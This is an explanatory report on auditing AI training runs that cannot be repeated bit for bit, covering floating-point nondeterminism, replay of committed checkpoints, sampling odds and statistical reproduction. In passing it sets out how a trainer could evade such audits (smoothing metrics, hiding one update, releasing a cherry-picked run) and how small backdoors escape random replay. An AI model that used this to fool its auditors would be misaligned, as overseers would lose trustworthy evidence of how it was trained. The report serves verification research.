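# Checking the history of AI training runs that cannot be exactly repeated

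## Why a training run is hard to repeat, and why an auditor would want to

A training run is the long computation that turns a neural network with random weights into a working model. The weights are the numbers that determine how the network responds to any input, and the run adjusts them a little at a time as it processes the training data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes runs that use hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and make thousands or millions of these adjustments.

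When a training run ends, the developer has the model's weights and any logs and intermediate copies it kept. An outsider who wants to know how the model was trained depends on the developer's account. The simplest way to check that account would be to repeat the run, but this is expensive for large models. It also tends to fail even when everyone is honest, because a second run with the same data, code and settings usually produces different weights. Engineers and arms-control researchers have therefore looked for checks that don't require repeating the whole run, and for ways to make exact repetition possible. They call the party that makes claims about a run the trainer, and the party that checks those claims the verifier.

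### One training step

A language model learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the program takes a batch of this text. In the forward pass, the network processes the batch and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A number called the loss measures how badly these predictions missed the actual text. The program then works backwards through the network to find the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Finally, the program updates the weights using a rule called the optimizer. The simplest optimizer changes each weight w to w − ηg, where g is the gradient for that weight and η is a small number called the learning rate. AdamW, a common choice, also keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and uses both to set the size of the change. Each AdamW step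 therefore depends on these averages as well as on the weights and the batch.

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) presents a system for auditing training that a client has outsourced to a provider. It defines a training step as a function that takes the complete state after step i − 1 and batch i, and returns the complete state after step i. The state includes the weights being trained, the optimizer's two averages, the step counters, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data. A checkpoint is a copy of this state saved to disk. Saving only the weights is not enough for the audit, because a program that resumes without the other items can depart from the original run even when the weights it starts from look plausible.

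Real chips compute something slightly different from the function's mathematical definition, and the difference depends on circumstances not mentioned in any training recipe. If chips computed the function exactly, a run of 100,000 steps should repeat to the last digit.

### Where the bits diverge

The first reason a training run is hard to repeat is that computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the sum. Most of the numbers in a training run are stored in floating point, with a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent. The format bfloat16, which is common in training, keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even whole numbers. The sum 256 + 1 falls halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties picks the value whose last binary digit is zero, which is 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again.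 So (256 + 1) + 1 = 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) = 258, even though every step is rounded correctly. Chips usually keep running totals in a wider 32-bit format, which shrinks such discrepancies without removing them. A demonstration in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different answers, though the true total is zero.

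Rounding makes a training run hard to repeat because machines can add the same numbers in different orders. Almost everything in a training step is a long sum, and a graphics processor (GPU) is fast because it splits sums into pieces and works on them at the same time. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the arithmetic of NVIDIA's closed matrix library and finds that the order of addition is the dominant influence on the final bits. The paper describes this order as a tree, in which each thread adds up the values it holds, the threads of a group combine their totals, and then the groups combine theirs. Changing the number of threads, or how the matrix is cut into tiles, changes the tree.

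The tree is not random. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, a GPU multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times and returned identical bits every time. The order depends on the choice of kernel, the small program that carries out one operation. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that libraries choose kernels by the shape of the matrices and the type of chip, while autotuners choose by timing the candidates. A change in batch size can therefore alter the result for an item already in the batch, which engineers call a failure of batch invariance.

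A single kernel on one machine does vary between runs when it uses atomic additions. Many cores add into the same memory cell, and the hardware guarantees that every addition happens but not the order, which depends on which core finishes first. The forward pass of a language model usually contains no atomic additions, but they are common in the backward pass through attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. Programmers can impose an order there, but this reduces throughput, and *DASH* (2026) measured a loss of up to 37.9% for one widely used attention program. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), which deals with running finished models, found atomic additions to be the only genuine source of run-to-run variation in its experiments, and only in a few kernels.

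Other differences arise within single instructions. Hardware can compute a × b + c as one fused multiply-add, which rounds once, or as a multiplication followed by an addition, which rounds twice, and compilers make different choices for different chips. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), which describes a language model built so that outsiders can replay any step of its training, adds that Apple's GPUs replace numbers very close to zero with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The matrix units of successive NVIDIA generations also differ in the width of their intermediate results, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). Yang and colleagues note that a driver update can also change the bits of the result, because the driver sometimes assembles the machine code when a program loads.

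Random numbers enter a run when the program sets the initial weights, shuffles the data or switches off parts of the network at random during training. Recording the seed, the number that starts the generator, is not enough to reproduce them, because one seed leads to different numbers on an ordinary processor, on NVIDIA's chips and on Apple's. Even on a single NVIDIA chip, which part of the chip draws which number depends on how the program divides the work. These differences make the runs diverge completely and immediately, whereas rounding differences shift them only slightly. Donaghy and colleagues avoid the problem with a generator that computes the value at position i directly from the seed and i.

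The order of the data can also change. Ordinary data loaders divide text according to the number of workers, so a run that continues on fewer machines groups the same text into different batches and computes different gradients.

Dividing the work across machines also changes the sums themselves. In data parallelism, copies of the model each process part of a batch and then add their gradients together. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices among chips, and context parallelism splits long stretches of text. Each method splits sums at points that depend on the number of chips, and a communication library then chooses the order in which to combine the pieces based on message size and network layout. Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on two GPUs and on four, with everything else unchanged. Repeated runs on two GPUs matched bit for bit, but the run on four did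 not match them. Using four GPUs instead of two changed 18 times as many of the model's output tokens in MXFP4, a 4-bit format that makes training cheaper, as in bfloat16. If trainers move to narrower formats to save money, their runs will be harder to repeat exactly unless they take special measures.

### Determinism and bitwise reproducibility

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish two properties that people often confuse. A computation is deterministic if it returns the same bits each time on the same machine with the same software. It is bitwise reproducible if it also returns the same bits on different hardware. The "deterministic mode" of a machine-learning framework provides determinism at most. PyTorch, the most widely used framework, limits its guarantee to one release on one platform, and Intel's mathematics library guarantees identical results only while the program, the instruction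 set and the number of threads stay fixed, as Yang and colleagues report.

Technical documents use "reproducible" in different senses. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide for people who train on the company's chips, calls a run reproducible when a fixed seed and configuration give the same trajectory on the same hardware and software, and treats bitwise determinism as a separate goal. Rhyner and colleagues use three grades: the same bits on repeated runs, across different ways of splitting the work, and across chips from different vendors.

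This distinction determines who can audit a run. A verifier can check a bitwise reproducible run on whatever hardware it owns and trusts, but to check a run that is only deterministic, it needs the same type of chip, software versions and arrangement of machines as the trainer.

One way to get identical results is to force every chip to add numbers in the same order. Another is to prevent rounding in the sums. In the example above, an accumulator with nine binary digits would have held 257 exactly, and both groupings would have given 258. Rhyner and colleagues apply this idea to 4-bit training, where the numbers have so few digits that the standard accumulator's 24 binary digits were enough to avoid rounding in 99.2% of matrix results, whatever the order of addition. Their program checks whether rounding has been avoided and uses exact arithmetic where the check fails or would seldom succeed.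 After 200 training steps, an 8-billion-parameter model was identical on AMD and NVIDIA chips. On AMD chips, the method lengthened each step by 11.8% to 60.5% at the larger input sizes. The result shows that the obstacle is one of engineering and computing time, although 200 steps is a small part of a run and the method depends on the numbers having few digits.

### Assurance from the process

Most evidence about an AI model comes from giving the finished model tasks and recording what it does. Process-based assurance instead bases trust in a model on how its developer trained it. Standards for aircraft software and industrial control systems have long taken a similar approach by prescribing how to develop software, and critics have long objected that a well-run process is far from enough to show that a particular product is safe.

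That criticism applies to AI too. Shavit concedes that the patterns relating a model's size and training to its performance could not reliably predict what a given model would be able to do. An audit can also correctly confirm that a trainer used exactly the data it declared, even if that data was harmful.

However, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) argue in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that black-box tests of a finished model are of limited use because they can miss hidden capabilities, and that an auditor who knows the training data can aim the tests better. If the data contained code for breaking into computers, the auditor knows to test for hacking ability. A backdoor, meaning behaviour that someone has planted to appear only on a secret cue, is hard to find by testing because testers who do not know the cue have little chance of triggering it. Evidence about the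 training process could expose the step that planted it.

Such evidence is relevant to process claims, which are statements about the history of a run. The easiest process claim to support is that the trainer used a given piece of data, such as a set of safety examples, because the trainer can point to the step where the data was used and the verifier can check that step. A claim that the trainer left some data out concerns every step of the run. This kind of claim matters for benchmarks, because an evaluator learns little from benchmark questions if the model trained on the answers. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method in which the trainer writes a signed log during the run, and it provides separate queries for the two kinds of claim.

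A third claim is about how much computing was used. Shavit puts this total first among the properties a verifier might establish, because it has correlated with what models can do. The record of one run can support a figure for that run, but it cannot rule out an undeclared second run.

Claims about rewards are harder to check. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a program or a person scores them, and the training steps make high-scoring answers more likely. To test a developer's claim that it never rewarded the model for deceiving users, a verifier needs the text of the tasks, the answers and the scoring rule. A separate program usually generates the answers, often with different kernels and a different layout from the training program, so the verifier may have to take them from the record instead of regenerating them.

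All of these claims depend on a further one, that no undeclared step took place. A trainer who added a single undeclared update could still describe every other step truthfully. Liu and Sharma therefore aim to give the verifier confidence that the declared inputs account for every update.

A standard format for such claims exists in outline. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) sorts them into data, code, software environment, settings, type of chip, and metadata such as start and end times, then has the developer sign them and tie them to the exact model file. The signature shows who made the claims and which file they concern, but not whether they are true, so the verifier still needs a way to test them against the computation.

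### Re-running and replaying

A re-run repeats the whole training run from its start. Choi and colleagues call this the brute-force solution and reject it because a government that relied on it would have to spend as much on computing for audits as all AI developers combined. An equally serious obstacle is that without bitwise reproducibility, or at least determinism and a copy of the trainer's setup, an honest re-run ends at different weights, so the verifier cannot tell from the mismatch whether the trainer lied.

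In a replay, the verifier repeats one training step, or a short segment, from a saved checkpoint, using the recorded batches, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Because the replay starts from the trainer's own state, rounding differences have only a few steps to grow. The verifier can require identical bits or accept a small difference, the tolerance, as rounding noise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says partial re-running can verify practically every property of a run, from the architecture to the data, provided the operator hands the full transcript to a data centre that both sides trust.

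A replay tests a transition between two states. If a trainer tampers with step 500 and computes step 501 correctly from the corrupted weights, a replay of step 501 alone will pass, as Xia and colleagues observe. To protect the verifier, each segment has to begin at the state where the previous one ended, the first has to begin at the declared starting weights, and the last has to end at the released model. Any undeclared update must then fall inside some segment, and that segment will fail if anyone replays it.

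### Fixing the record before the check

The chain is of little use if the trainer can rewrite it after learning which segments the verifier will replay. Cryptographic hashing makes such changes detectable with little computation. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. The trainer commits to a record by publishing its hash early, and cannot later substitute another record unnoticed. The hash reveals nothing about the record if the trainer mixes in random bits so that outsiders cannot test guesses. A Merkle tree extends this to many records at once. The trainer hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. To prove later that a record was among 100,000, the trainer provides the record and 17 hashes, one for each level of the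 tree. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for scientific work, commits to all the checkpoints from one pass through the data with a single root, then keeps only the segments drawn for checking, which saves a great deal of storage.

The order of steps matters as much as the mathematics. In the protocol of Xia and colleagues, the provider first seals the complete record. The auditor then uses a public source of random numbers, which neither side controls, to select the steps to replay. Xia and colleagues also warn that a valid hash does not certify that the computation took place. A provider can seal a fabricated record, so the auditor relies on the replay to detect fabrication.

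Bitwise reproducibility also lets a verifier check a replay by comparing hashes, which are short strings. Two checkpoints that differ in even one bit have unrelated hashes, so if the replay is not exact, the verifier must obtain the trainer's full checkpoint, confirm that it matches the commitment, and measure the distance between the two sets of weights.

### How many replays are enough

Suppose a fraction s of the segments in a sealed record are false. A verifier who replays one segment at random has a chance 1 − s of landing on an honest one. If it makes k independent draws, the chance that every draw lands on an honest segment is (1 − s)^k, so the chance of catching at least one false segment is

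1 − (1 − s)^k.

If s is 1% and k is 300, this comes to about 95%. The formula does not depend on the length of the run, so 300 replays give the same confidence for a run of a million segments as for one of 30,000. As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence takes about 3/s replays.

Other kinds of audit use the same rule. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues used it in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* to check whether a storage company still holds a customer's file. If the company has damaged 1% of 10,000 blocks, a request for 460 random blocks has a more than 99% chance of revealing the damage. In a short training run, a verifier who never checks the same step twice is slightly more likely to find a false step than the formula predicts. For ten checks in a run of 200 steps, Xia and colleagues calculate the exact probability as 5.00% if one step is false, 22.83% if five are and 40.85%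 if ten are.

Replaying a random sample of training steps is unlikely to catch a small falsehood. If one step in 100,000 is false, 300 replays have about a 0.3% chance of catching it, and a verifier would have to replay 95,000 steps to raise that chance to 95%. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and aim to catch trainers who misreport a substantial part of their data. Ateniese and colleagues got around the same limit for stored data by adding redundant blocks, so that slight damage can be repaired and serious damage has to be widespread enough for sampling to detect. Training has no equivalent protection. Donaghy and colleagues cite evidence that a few data points are enough to plant a backdoor, a change small enough for random replays to miss.

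A verifier can try to sample the steps most likely to be false. Xia and colleagues flag steps with sudden changes in the reported loss or unusually large or small weight updates, then sample the flagged steps more heavily. In 200-step runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, the flagged group contained 9 of 15 steps with a falsified learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. On a smaller model, they compared audits sized to have a 90% chance of checking at least one false step. Their method took 49% and 67% less time than uniform sampling in two learning-rate cases, but 38% more in a case where none of the skipped updates were flagged. They set the audit sizes knowing which steps were false, which a real verifier would not know. A trainer who knows the ranking rule can also smooth the reported numbers so that false steps are less likely to be flagged.

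The formula also assumes that a replay always gives the correct result. If the verifier must allow a tolerance for rounding noise, a replay exposes a false segment only with some probability d, and the chance of detection drops to 1 − (1 − ds)^k. This reduces the check's soundness, which is how reliably it rejects false records. Repeated replays also reduce its completeness, which is how reliably it accepts honest ones. If a single honest replay falls outside the tolerance one time in a thousand, a verifier who performs 300 replays and rejects on any failure will reject about 26% of honest trainers. A wider tolerance reduces these false rejections but makes false segments harder to detect.

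## Experiments that repeat one recipe and compare the resulting models

By 2021 engineers knew that training the same network twice gives two different networks, and most attributed the difference to the random starting weights. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tested that explanation on a 14-layer network that sorts the small pictures in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. For each source of variation, they trained 100 networks while holding the other sources fixed. The sources were the starting weights, the order of the data, the random cropping and flipping of the pictures, and the nondeterministic kernels in NVIDIA's neural-network library.

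The networks were about 90% accurate. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.22 to 0.25 percentage points when only one source of randomness varied, and 0.26 when all of them varied together. Any two networks gave different answers on about 10.6% of the test pictures. Rounding noise from the library caused as much variation as new starting weights.

Summers and Dinneen then looked for the smallest change that would have this effect. They kept everything else fixed and changed one weight in the first layer to the next value that a 32-bit number can hold, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After one pass through the data, the accuracies of the original and altered networks differed by 0.18 percentage points. The gap was 2.33 points after two passes and 10.42 after three. By the end of training the accuracies were almost equal, at 90.12% against 90.0%, but across 100 runs with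 one-bit changes, pairs of finished networks still disagreed on 10.6% of the pictures. A small language model and a larger image network behaved similarly.

### How a rounding difference grows

Suppose two copies of a network differ by a tiny vector δ in their weights and then take the same training step on the same batch. Their gradients differ slightly, because the copies stand at slightly different points on the loss surface. With the simplest optimizer, the difference after the step is approximately

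δ′ ≈ (I − ηH)δ,

where η is the learning rate, I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the surface curves. Along a direction with curvature λ, the step multiplies the difference by 1 − ηλ. The difference shrinks where the surface curves gently upwards. It grows where the surface curves downwards, or so steeply upwards that the step overshoots the bottom (ηλ greater than 2). Growth of 1% per step comes to a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 steps.

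Downward curvature in the loss surface explains why depth matters. The loss surface of a one-layer linear classifier has none, and when Summers and Dinneen changed single bits in such models, no test predictions changed. Adding one hidden layer restored the full variation between models.

AdamW can amplify a difference faster. It divides the average gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient, so on the first step nearly every weight moves by about the learning rate, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. When a gradient is close to zero, rounding can give it opposite signs in the two copies, so the weight moves in opposite directions.

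The formula describes only small differences. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that the distance between diverging networks did not grow exponentially over a whole run. They mainly studied when in training a small disturbance matters. They trained a 20-layer image network up to a chosen step, copied it, disturbed the copy, and trained both to the end with identical batches and deterministic arithmetic. They then measured how far the loss rose along a straight line between the two sets of final weights. This rise, called the loss barrier, is close to zero if both networks ended in the same valley of the loss surface.

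Disturbing a single weight at the start reliably produced a barrier. Equally small disturbances made 0.5% of the way through training produced much lower barriers, and after the halfway point only a disturbance a tenth as large as the initial weights had any effect. Two networks can look different merely because their neurons are in a different order, but reordering the neurons to match did not lower the barriers.

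Summers and Dinneen had found that the start of training mattered less. When they switched on the nondeterminism only after 50 of 500 passes, the final accuracies varied almost as much as when it was on from the start. But the two experiments measured different things. Summers and Dinneen let noise in at every later step, whereas Kwok and colleagues disturbed training only once. Two networks in the same valley can also answer individual questions differently, so a re-run from a late checkpoint may end close to the original model without giving all the same answers.

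### Repeated pretraining of language models

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns from general text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 pretraining runs to an existing family of models, giving ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Every run trained for 143,000 steps on the same 300-billion-token collection, but each run's random seed changed the starting weights and the contents of the batches.

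Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was consistent across seeds, but individual answers varied much more. Agreement between two runs' answers settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, with sudden loss spikes and lower final accuracy.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, took five of the ten runs at each size and compared the probabilities those runs gave to possible next tokens. Between roughly steps 256 and 2,000, the runs' predictions moved apart even though the loss kept falling. Runs of the larger models later became more similar again, but runs of the smallest models finished about as far apart as they had started. The runs agreed most on common words and function words such as "the", and least on rare words.

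These seeds changed the starting weights and the data order, which an honest re-run would keep. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared re-runs that kept both, using a 1-billion-parameter model from DataDecide. DataDecide is a set of models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released with three seeds for each of 25 data recipes. They pretrained the model twice more from its own seed. The starting weights and data order matched the original's exactly, but the chips and some software versions differed.

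In a short test of three runs on the same model of hardware, the weights differed by 2.5 parts in a million after the first step and by 2% after 100 steps. Differences appeared later in the training log because it printed only four digits. The logged overall size of the gradient first differed between steps 4 and 6, and the logged loss between steps 7 and 26. In the first full re-run, the weights at step 2,500 were 86% as far from the original's as those of a run from another seed, and 94% as far at the end, after 69,369 steps. Relative to the size of the weights, the re-run finished 1.34 from the original, and runs from different seeds finished 1.42 apart. Two unrelated sets of weights of equal size would be about √2, or 1.41, apart.

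The re-runs still performed as well as the original on average. To see whether they also behaved alike, Chang and colleagues gave the models the same post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They then measured how often each of 3,212 jailbreaks, prompts written to get past those refusals, succeeded on each model. Success rates correlated at 0.985 between models built on the same pretraining run. The correlation was 0.844 between models built on a run and those built on its same-seed re-runs, barely above the 0.814 for runs with different seeds. The program that labelled the answers missed many refusals, but human labels on four of the models also showed closer agreement within a pretraining run than between runs.

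### Comparing a re-run with the released model

Comparing final weights fails even with a tolerance, because a tolerance wide enough to accept the honest 1-billion-parameter re-run would come close to accepting a run from any seed. The cosine similarity between the re-run's weights and the original's was 0.110, compared with 0.0004 for runs from different seeds. This faint resemblance may be evidence of a shared seed, but it cannot show that every training step was done honestly.

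Repeat runs match more closely when compared on average loss. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), a paper on optimizers, reports eight repeat runs with unchanged seeds, all within 0.0029 of the original results. A tolerance chosen by intuition can still be too strict. Before their large re-runs, Chang and colleagues repeated a 150-million-parameter run and required its results on eleven sets of unseen text to stay within 1% of the original's throughout. The largest gap was 4.7% during training and 2.0% at the end. To find out why, they trained a second copy for 7,500 steps, and the two copies differed from each other by at least as much.

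A tolerance that accepts honest runs also hides small changes to the recipe. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) uses the spread between runs that differ only in their seed as the baseline for judging any claimed effect. In its experiments, this spread was about twice the error that comes from the limited number of test questions. For a 3-billion-parameter model, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average test scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 from three seeds. An added stage of training on artificial text raised the scores by 1.7 to 1.9 points. A verifier could probably have detected that stage if the trainer had concealed it, but could not have distinguished a 0.2-point change from the variation between seeds.

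Re-runs work much better for post-training, which is shorter and starts from trained weights. Chang and colleagues post-trained twelve models a second time from the same base models and seeds, dividing the work differently among the GPUs. The weights did not match, but the jailbreak results correlated at 0.9999 after a correction for sampling noise.

They also found a mistake in Ai2's public documentation while testing their method. They tried to reproduce a post-trained model that Ai2 had released, starting from the base weights named in the documentation. After the first stage of post-training, their weights were 4,955 units from Ai2's, although two of their own runs with different seeds were only 42.6 apart. Ai2 had started from another branch of the same repository, and re-running from that branch reduced the distance to 15.6. The error was apparently innocent, and re-running the training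 revealed it even though no checkpoint matched bit for bit.

### Statistical reproduction

Since an honest re-run of pretraining lands somewhere within a spread, an auditor could measure the spread. In statistical reproduction, the auditor trains several models by the stated recipe and asks whether the released model looks like one of them. Chang and colleagues used a check of this kind on their re-runs, with Ai2's three released models as the reference. If x is the result of the model under test, m the mean of n reference runs and σ the standard deviation between runs, the score is

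z = |x − m| / (σ√(1 + 1/n)),

and the model passes if z is at most 2. The 1/n allows for error in the mean, and the 1 allows for the tested run's own luck.

Because of that luck, extra reference runs help only up to a point. On Chang and colleagues' average of ten benchmarks, σ was 0.58 percentage points, so with three reference runs, a model could score up to 1.3 points above or below their mean and still pass. An undeclared change that shifted the expected score by 1.3 points would go undetected about half the time. Even with unlimited reference runs, the margin would still be 1.2 points.

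The auditor also has to know σ. Chang and colleagues estimated it from 75 runs across 25 recipes. An auditor with just three runs of one recipe could estimate it only very roughly, and the usual small-sample correction would widen the 95% margin from about 2.3 standard deviations to about 5. With ten runs, the margin would be 2.4.

The method therefore takes a lot of computing. Chang and colleagues used 2,230 hours of computing on H200 GPUs for three pretraining runs of a 1-billion-parameter model. They cite another team's ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, which took about 15,000 hours each on the older A100. Whatever the model's size, the method takes several times as much computing as a single re-run, and Choi and colleagues considered even one re-run too demanding. Using smaller models instead is risky, because the outliers that van der Wal and colleagues found appeared only at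 the largest size they studied. An auditor who had set the margin from the smaller models might have accused an honest trainer whose run had gone badly.

The check also covers only what the auditor measures. Both same-seed re-runs passed easily, with scores of 0.43 and 0.20 on loss, although they were vulnerable to noticeably different jailbreaks from the original. A model with a planted backdoor would also pass if the backdoor did not change average loss or accuracy. Adding jailbreak results to the check would not help much, because they vary so widely between honest runs. Across all 25 recipes, jailbreak results correlated at 0.811 between two runs of the same recipe and at 0.779 between models trained on different data. When Chang and colleagues used jailbreak results to identify the data recipes of unfamiliar runs, they were right for 24 of 50 models. That is far better than the one in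 25 expected by chance, but it is weak grounds for accusing a trainer of using other data.

A trainer could also follow the stated recipe ten times and release the model whose behaviour it liked best. That model would fall within the spread because it came from the stated recipe, so the auditor would learn nothing about the selection.

### When runs of one recipe behave differently

Chang and colleagues compared 91 jailbreak templates. The template that worked best on one model was also the best on a model from another run of the same recipe in only 27% of pairs, compared with 67% when the two models shared a pretraining run. This is evidence that a recipe alone does not determine how a model behaves, so a verifier who approves a recipe could not assume that every model made from it is equivalent. A developer who tests one run and releases another would need to repeat the tests, even if the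 recipe had not changed.

The recipe still accounted for about 49% of the variation between models in how often jailbreaks succeeded overall, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the post-training seed, though the margins of error are wide. The experiments also only covered models of up to 1 billion parameters. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models drew closer together late in training, so runs of a much larger model might differ less. However, Chang and colleagues found a clear gap at every size they tried between 150 million and 1 billion parameters.

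Every run of a recipe has the same list of data and settings, so a verifier cannot use that list to work out which of the possible models the trainer released. Saved checkpoints are specific to one run, and they let a verifier trace the released model back through that run and test earlier versions to see when a behaviour appeared.

A model's answers can also help identify the run that produced it. With 50 randomly chosen jailbreak prompts, Chang and colleagues matched a model to the right one of 75 pretraining runs 98% of the time, even after post-training with a new seed. A verifier could use such a test to check whether a released model descends from the base model that the trainer declared. The researchers tried it only on models with the same kind of post-training, and a different kind might make the matching less accurate.

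## Large production runs: hardware failures, restarts and manual changes

The models in those experiments had at most a few billion parameters, and each run followed a fixed recipe. When developers train their largest models, chips fail and engineers change the recipe during the run. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open language models, notes that full daily accounts of such runs are rare. One exception is the logbook of OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter language model that Meta trained in late 2021.

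*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a training run that used 992 A100 GPUs for about two months. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 machines. At each manual restart, engineers paused training, ran diagnostic tests, removed the suspect machines and resumed from the last checkpoint. The team replaced far more machines than these restarts could explain, so Zhang and colleagues estimated that the system had also restarted itself at least 70 times. The paper gives only an estimate of these automatic restarts, although the team kept a 114-page logbook.

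The logbook entries are short. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes, quotes several, including "We need to swap out 68" and "Node failure at ~1950 steps". An approximate step number is enough for an engineer restarting from a checkpoint, but a verifier replaying the steps around the failure would need the exact number.

By 2024, Meta had automated most of this work. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days in the pretraining of a 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. Training stopped 466 times, or about once every 2.8 hours. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for maintenance or for changes to the configuration or data. The other 419 were unexpected, but only three interruptions needed significant work by hand. Meta's counts for the unexpected stops were:

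| Cause | Interruptions |
|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 |
| GPU main memory | 72 |
| Software bug | 54 |
| Other GPU parts | 42 |
| Network switch or cable | 35 |
| Unplanned machine maintenance | 32 |
| Silent data corruption | 6 |
| All other causes | 30 |

People also stop runs on purpose. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers at the Chinese technology company restarted jobs 9,582 times over three months to change code or data. These restarts made up 17.3% of all incidents. A three-month run on 9,600 GPUs had 175 incidents, including 20 manual changes. A one-month run of a larger model on the same cluster had 125 incidents, including 31 manual changes, about one a day.

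### Machines that have changed

Repeating a run exactly requires the original arrangement of machines, but in large runs developers change this arrangement by design. Meta pretrained Llama 3 on 8,192 GPUs in one stage, with 64 groups each processing part of the batch, and on 16,384 GPUs in 128 groups in another. For training on long texts, it kept the 16,384 GPUs but used 8 groups and split each text into pieces.

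Hardware failures also change the arrangement of chips. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes training on several pods of 8,960 TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in more than one data centre. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. The system dropped the affected group of chips, called a slice, and continued with the others. This took tens of seconds, whereas waiting for replacement machines would have taken ten minutes or more. With fewer slices, the system has to divide the batch differently, so a later replay may need the same number of slices to produce the same bits.

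Sometimes even the type of chip changes during a run. Marin, an open project that publishes its experiments, began training a 32-billion-parameter model on TPU v5p chips that the cloud provider could take back at any time. When these became scarce, the team moved the run to older TPU v4 chips and adjusted the program to fit them, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

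A trainer that rents machines may not know which ones it used. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes a run on up to 4,096 A100 GPUs that was assigned a new, anonymised selection of machines at each restart. The team therefore could not keep a history of suspect machines.

For a replay, the log would need to record the type and number of chips at each step, how the program divided the model and the batch among them, and the versions of all the software. The chips' serial numbers matter less, because healthy chips of the same type should return the same bits. A list of machines is not enough. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a report on open training software, includes such a list but warns that it does not identify the software that ran. For example, starting a job from a different kind of command-line session can select a different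 version of Python.

Even with a complete log, the verifier needs a cluster like the original for a short time. At the speed Meta reported, one Llama 3 step on 16,384 GPUs takes roughly six seconds. If checkpoints were 100 steps apart, replaying 300 segments would occupy the whole cluster for about two days, not counting the time to load each checkpoint. That would repeat only 2.5% of the 1.2 million steps in the learning-rate schedule, but few outsiders have such a cluster.

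### Faults that remain in the weights

Most failures stop a run and leave the last checkpoint intact, so the restarted run can repeat the lost steps. In silent data corruption, however, a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error, and training continues. Since the machines add their gradients together at every step, one wrong gradient changes every copy of the model. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults during training, describes silent data corruption as a regular occurrence in large runs.

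When a chip makes an undetected error, the wrong number becomes part of the weights, and a verifier who replays that step on healthy chips gets a result that differs from the record. The verifier cannot tell from the mismatch alone whether a chip failed or the trainer falsified the step, so an honest trainer may come under suspicion.

Google has used replay to find such faults since its first Gemini models. *Gemini* (2023) gives the company's estimate that silent corruption would affect training every week or two. On earlier large runs, engineers could spend many hours finding the faulty machine, and then had to go back and repeat many possibly corrupt steps. For Gemini 2.5, Google made the check part of training:

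1. A central program monitors the run's metrics and flags any step that looks suspicious.
2. The system immediately repeats that step with the same inputs.
3. It compares checksums, short numbers computed from each chip's intermediate results, between the two attempts.
4. If a chip's own calculation produced different checksums from the same inputs, the system removes that chip from the run.

Google replayed about 0.25% of the steps in this way, and 6% of the replays exposed hardware corruption. In 100,000 steps, that would be 250 replays and 15 corrupted steps. The method works only if the computation is deterministic, because otherwise rounding differences would change the checksums even on healthy chips. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) lists strict deterministic repeatability among the design requirements, for testing and detecting failures.

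The true number of corrupted steps could be higher, since Google replayed only steps with suspicious metrics. A chip that made the same mistake every time could also go undetected, because both attempts would produce the same wrong checksum if that chip did the same work each time.

ByteDance uses replay to find faulty machines when other checks fail. NVIDIA's diagnostic tool found only 70% of the faulty machines in ByteDance's clusters, and one fault took more than eight hours of stress testing to locate. In replay, the system divides the machines into groups, and each group trains a smaller version of the model. The system then repeats the test with new groups, separating all machines that were together the first time. With 24 machines in groups of four, one failing group in each round is enough to identify a single bad machine. The method does not show which earlier training steps that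 machine corrupted, because it doesn't repeat them.

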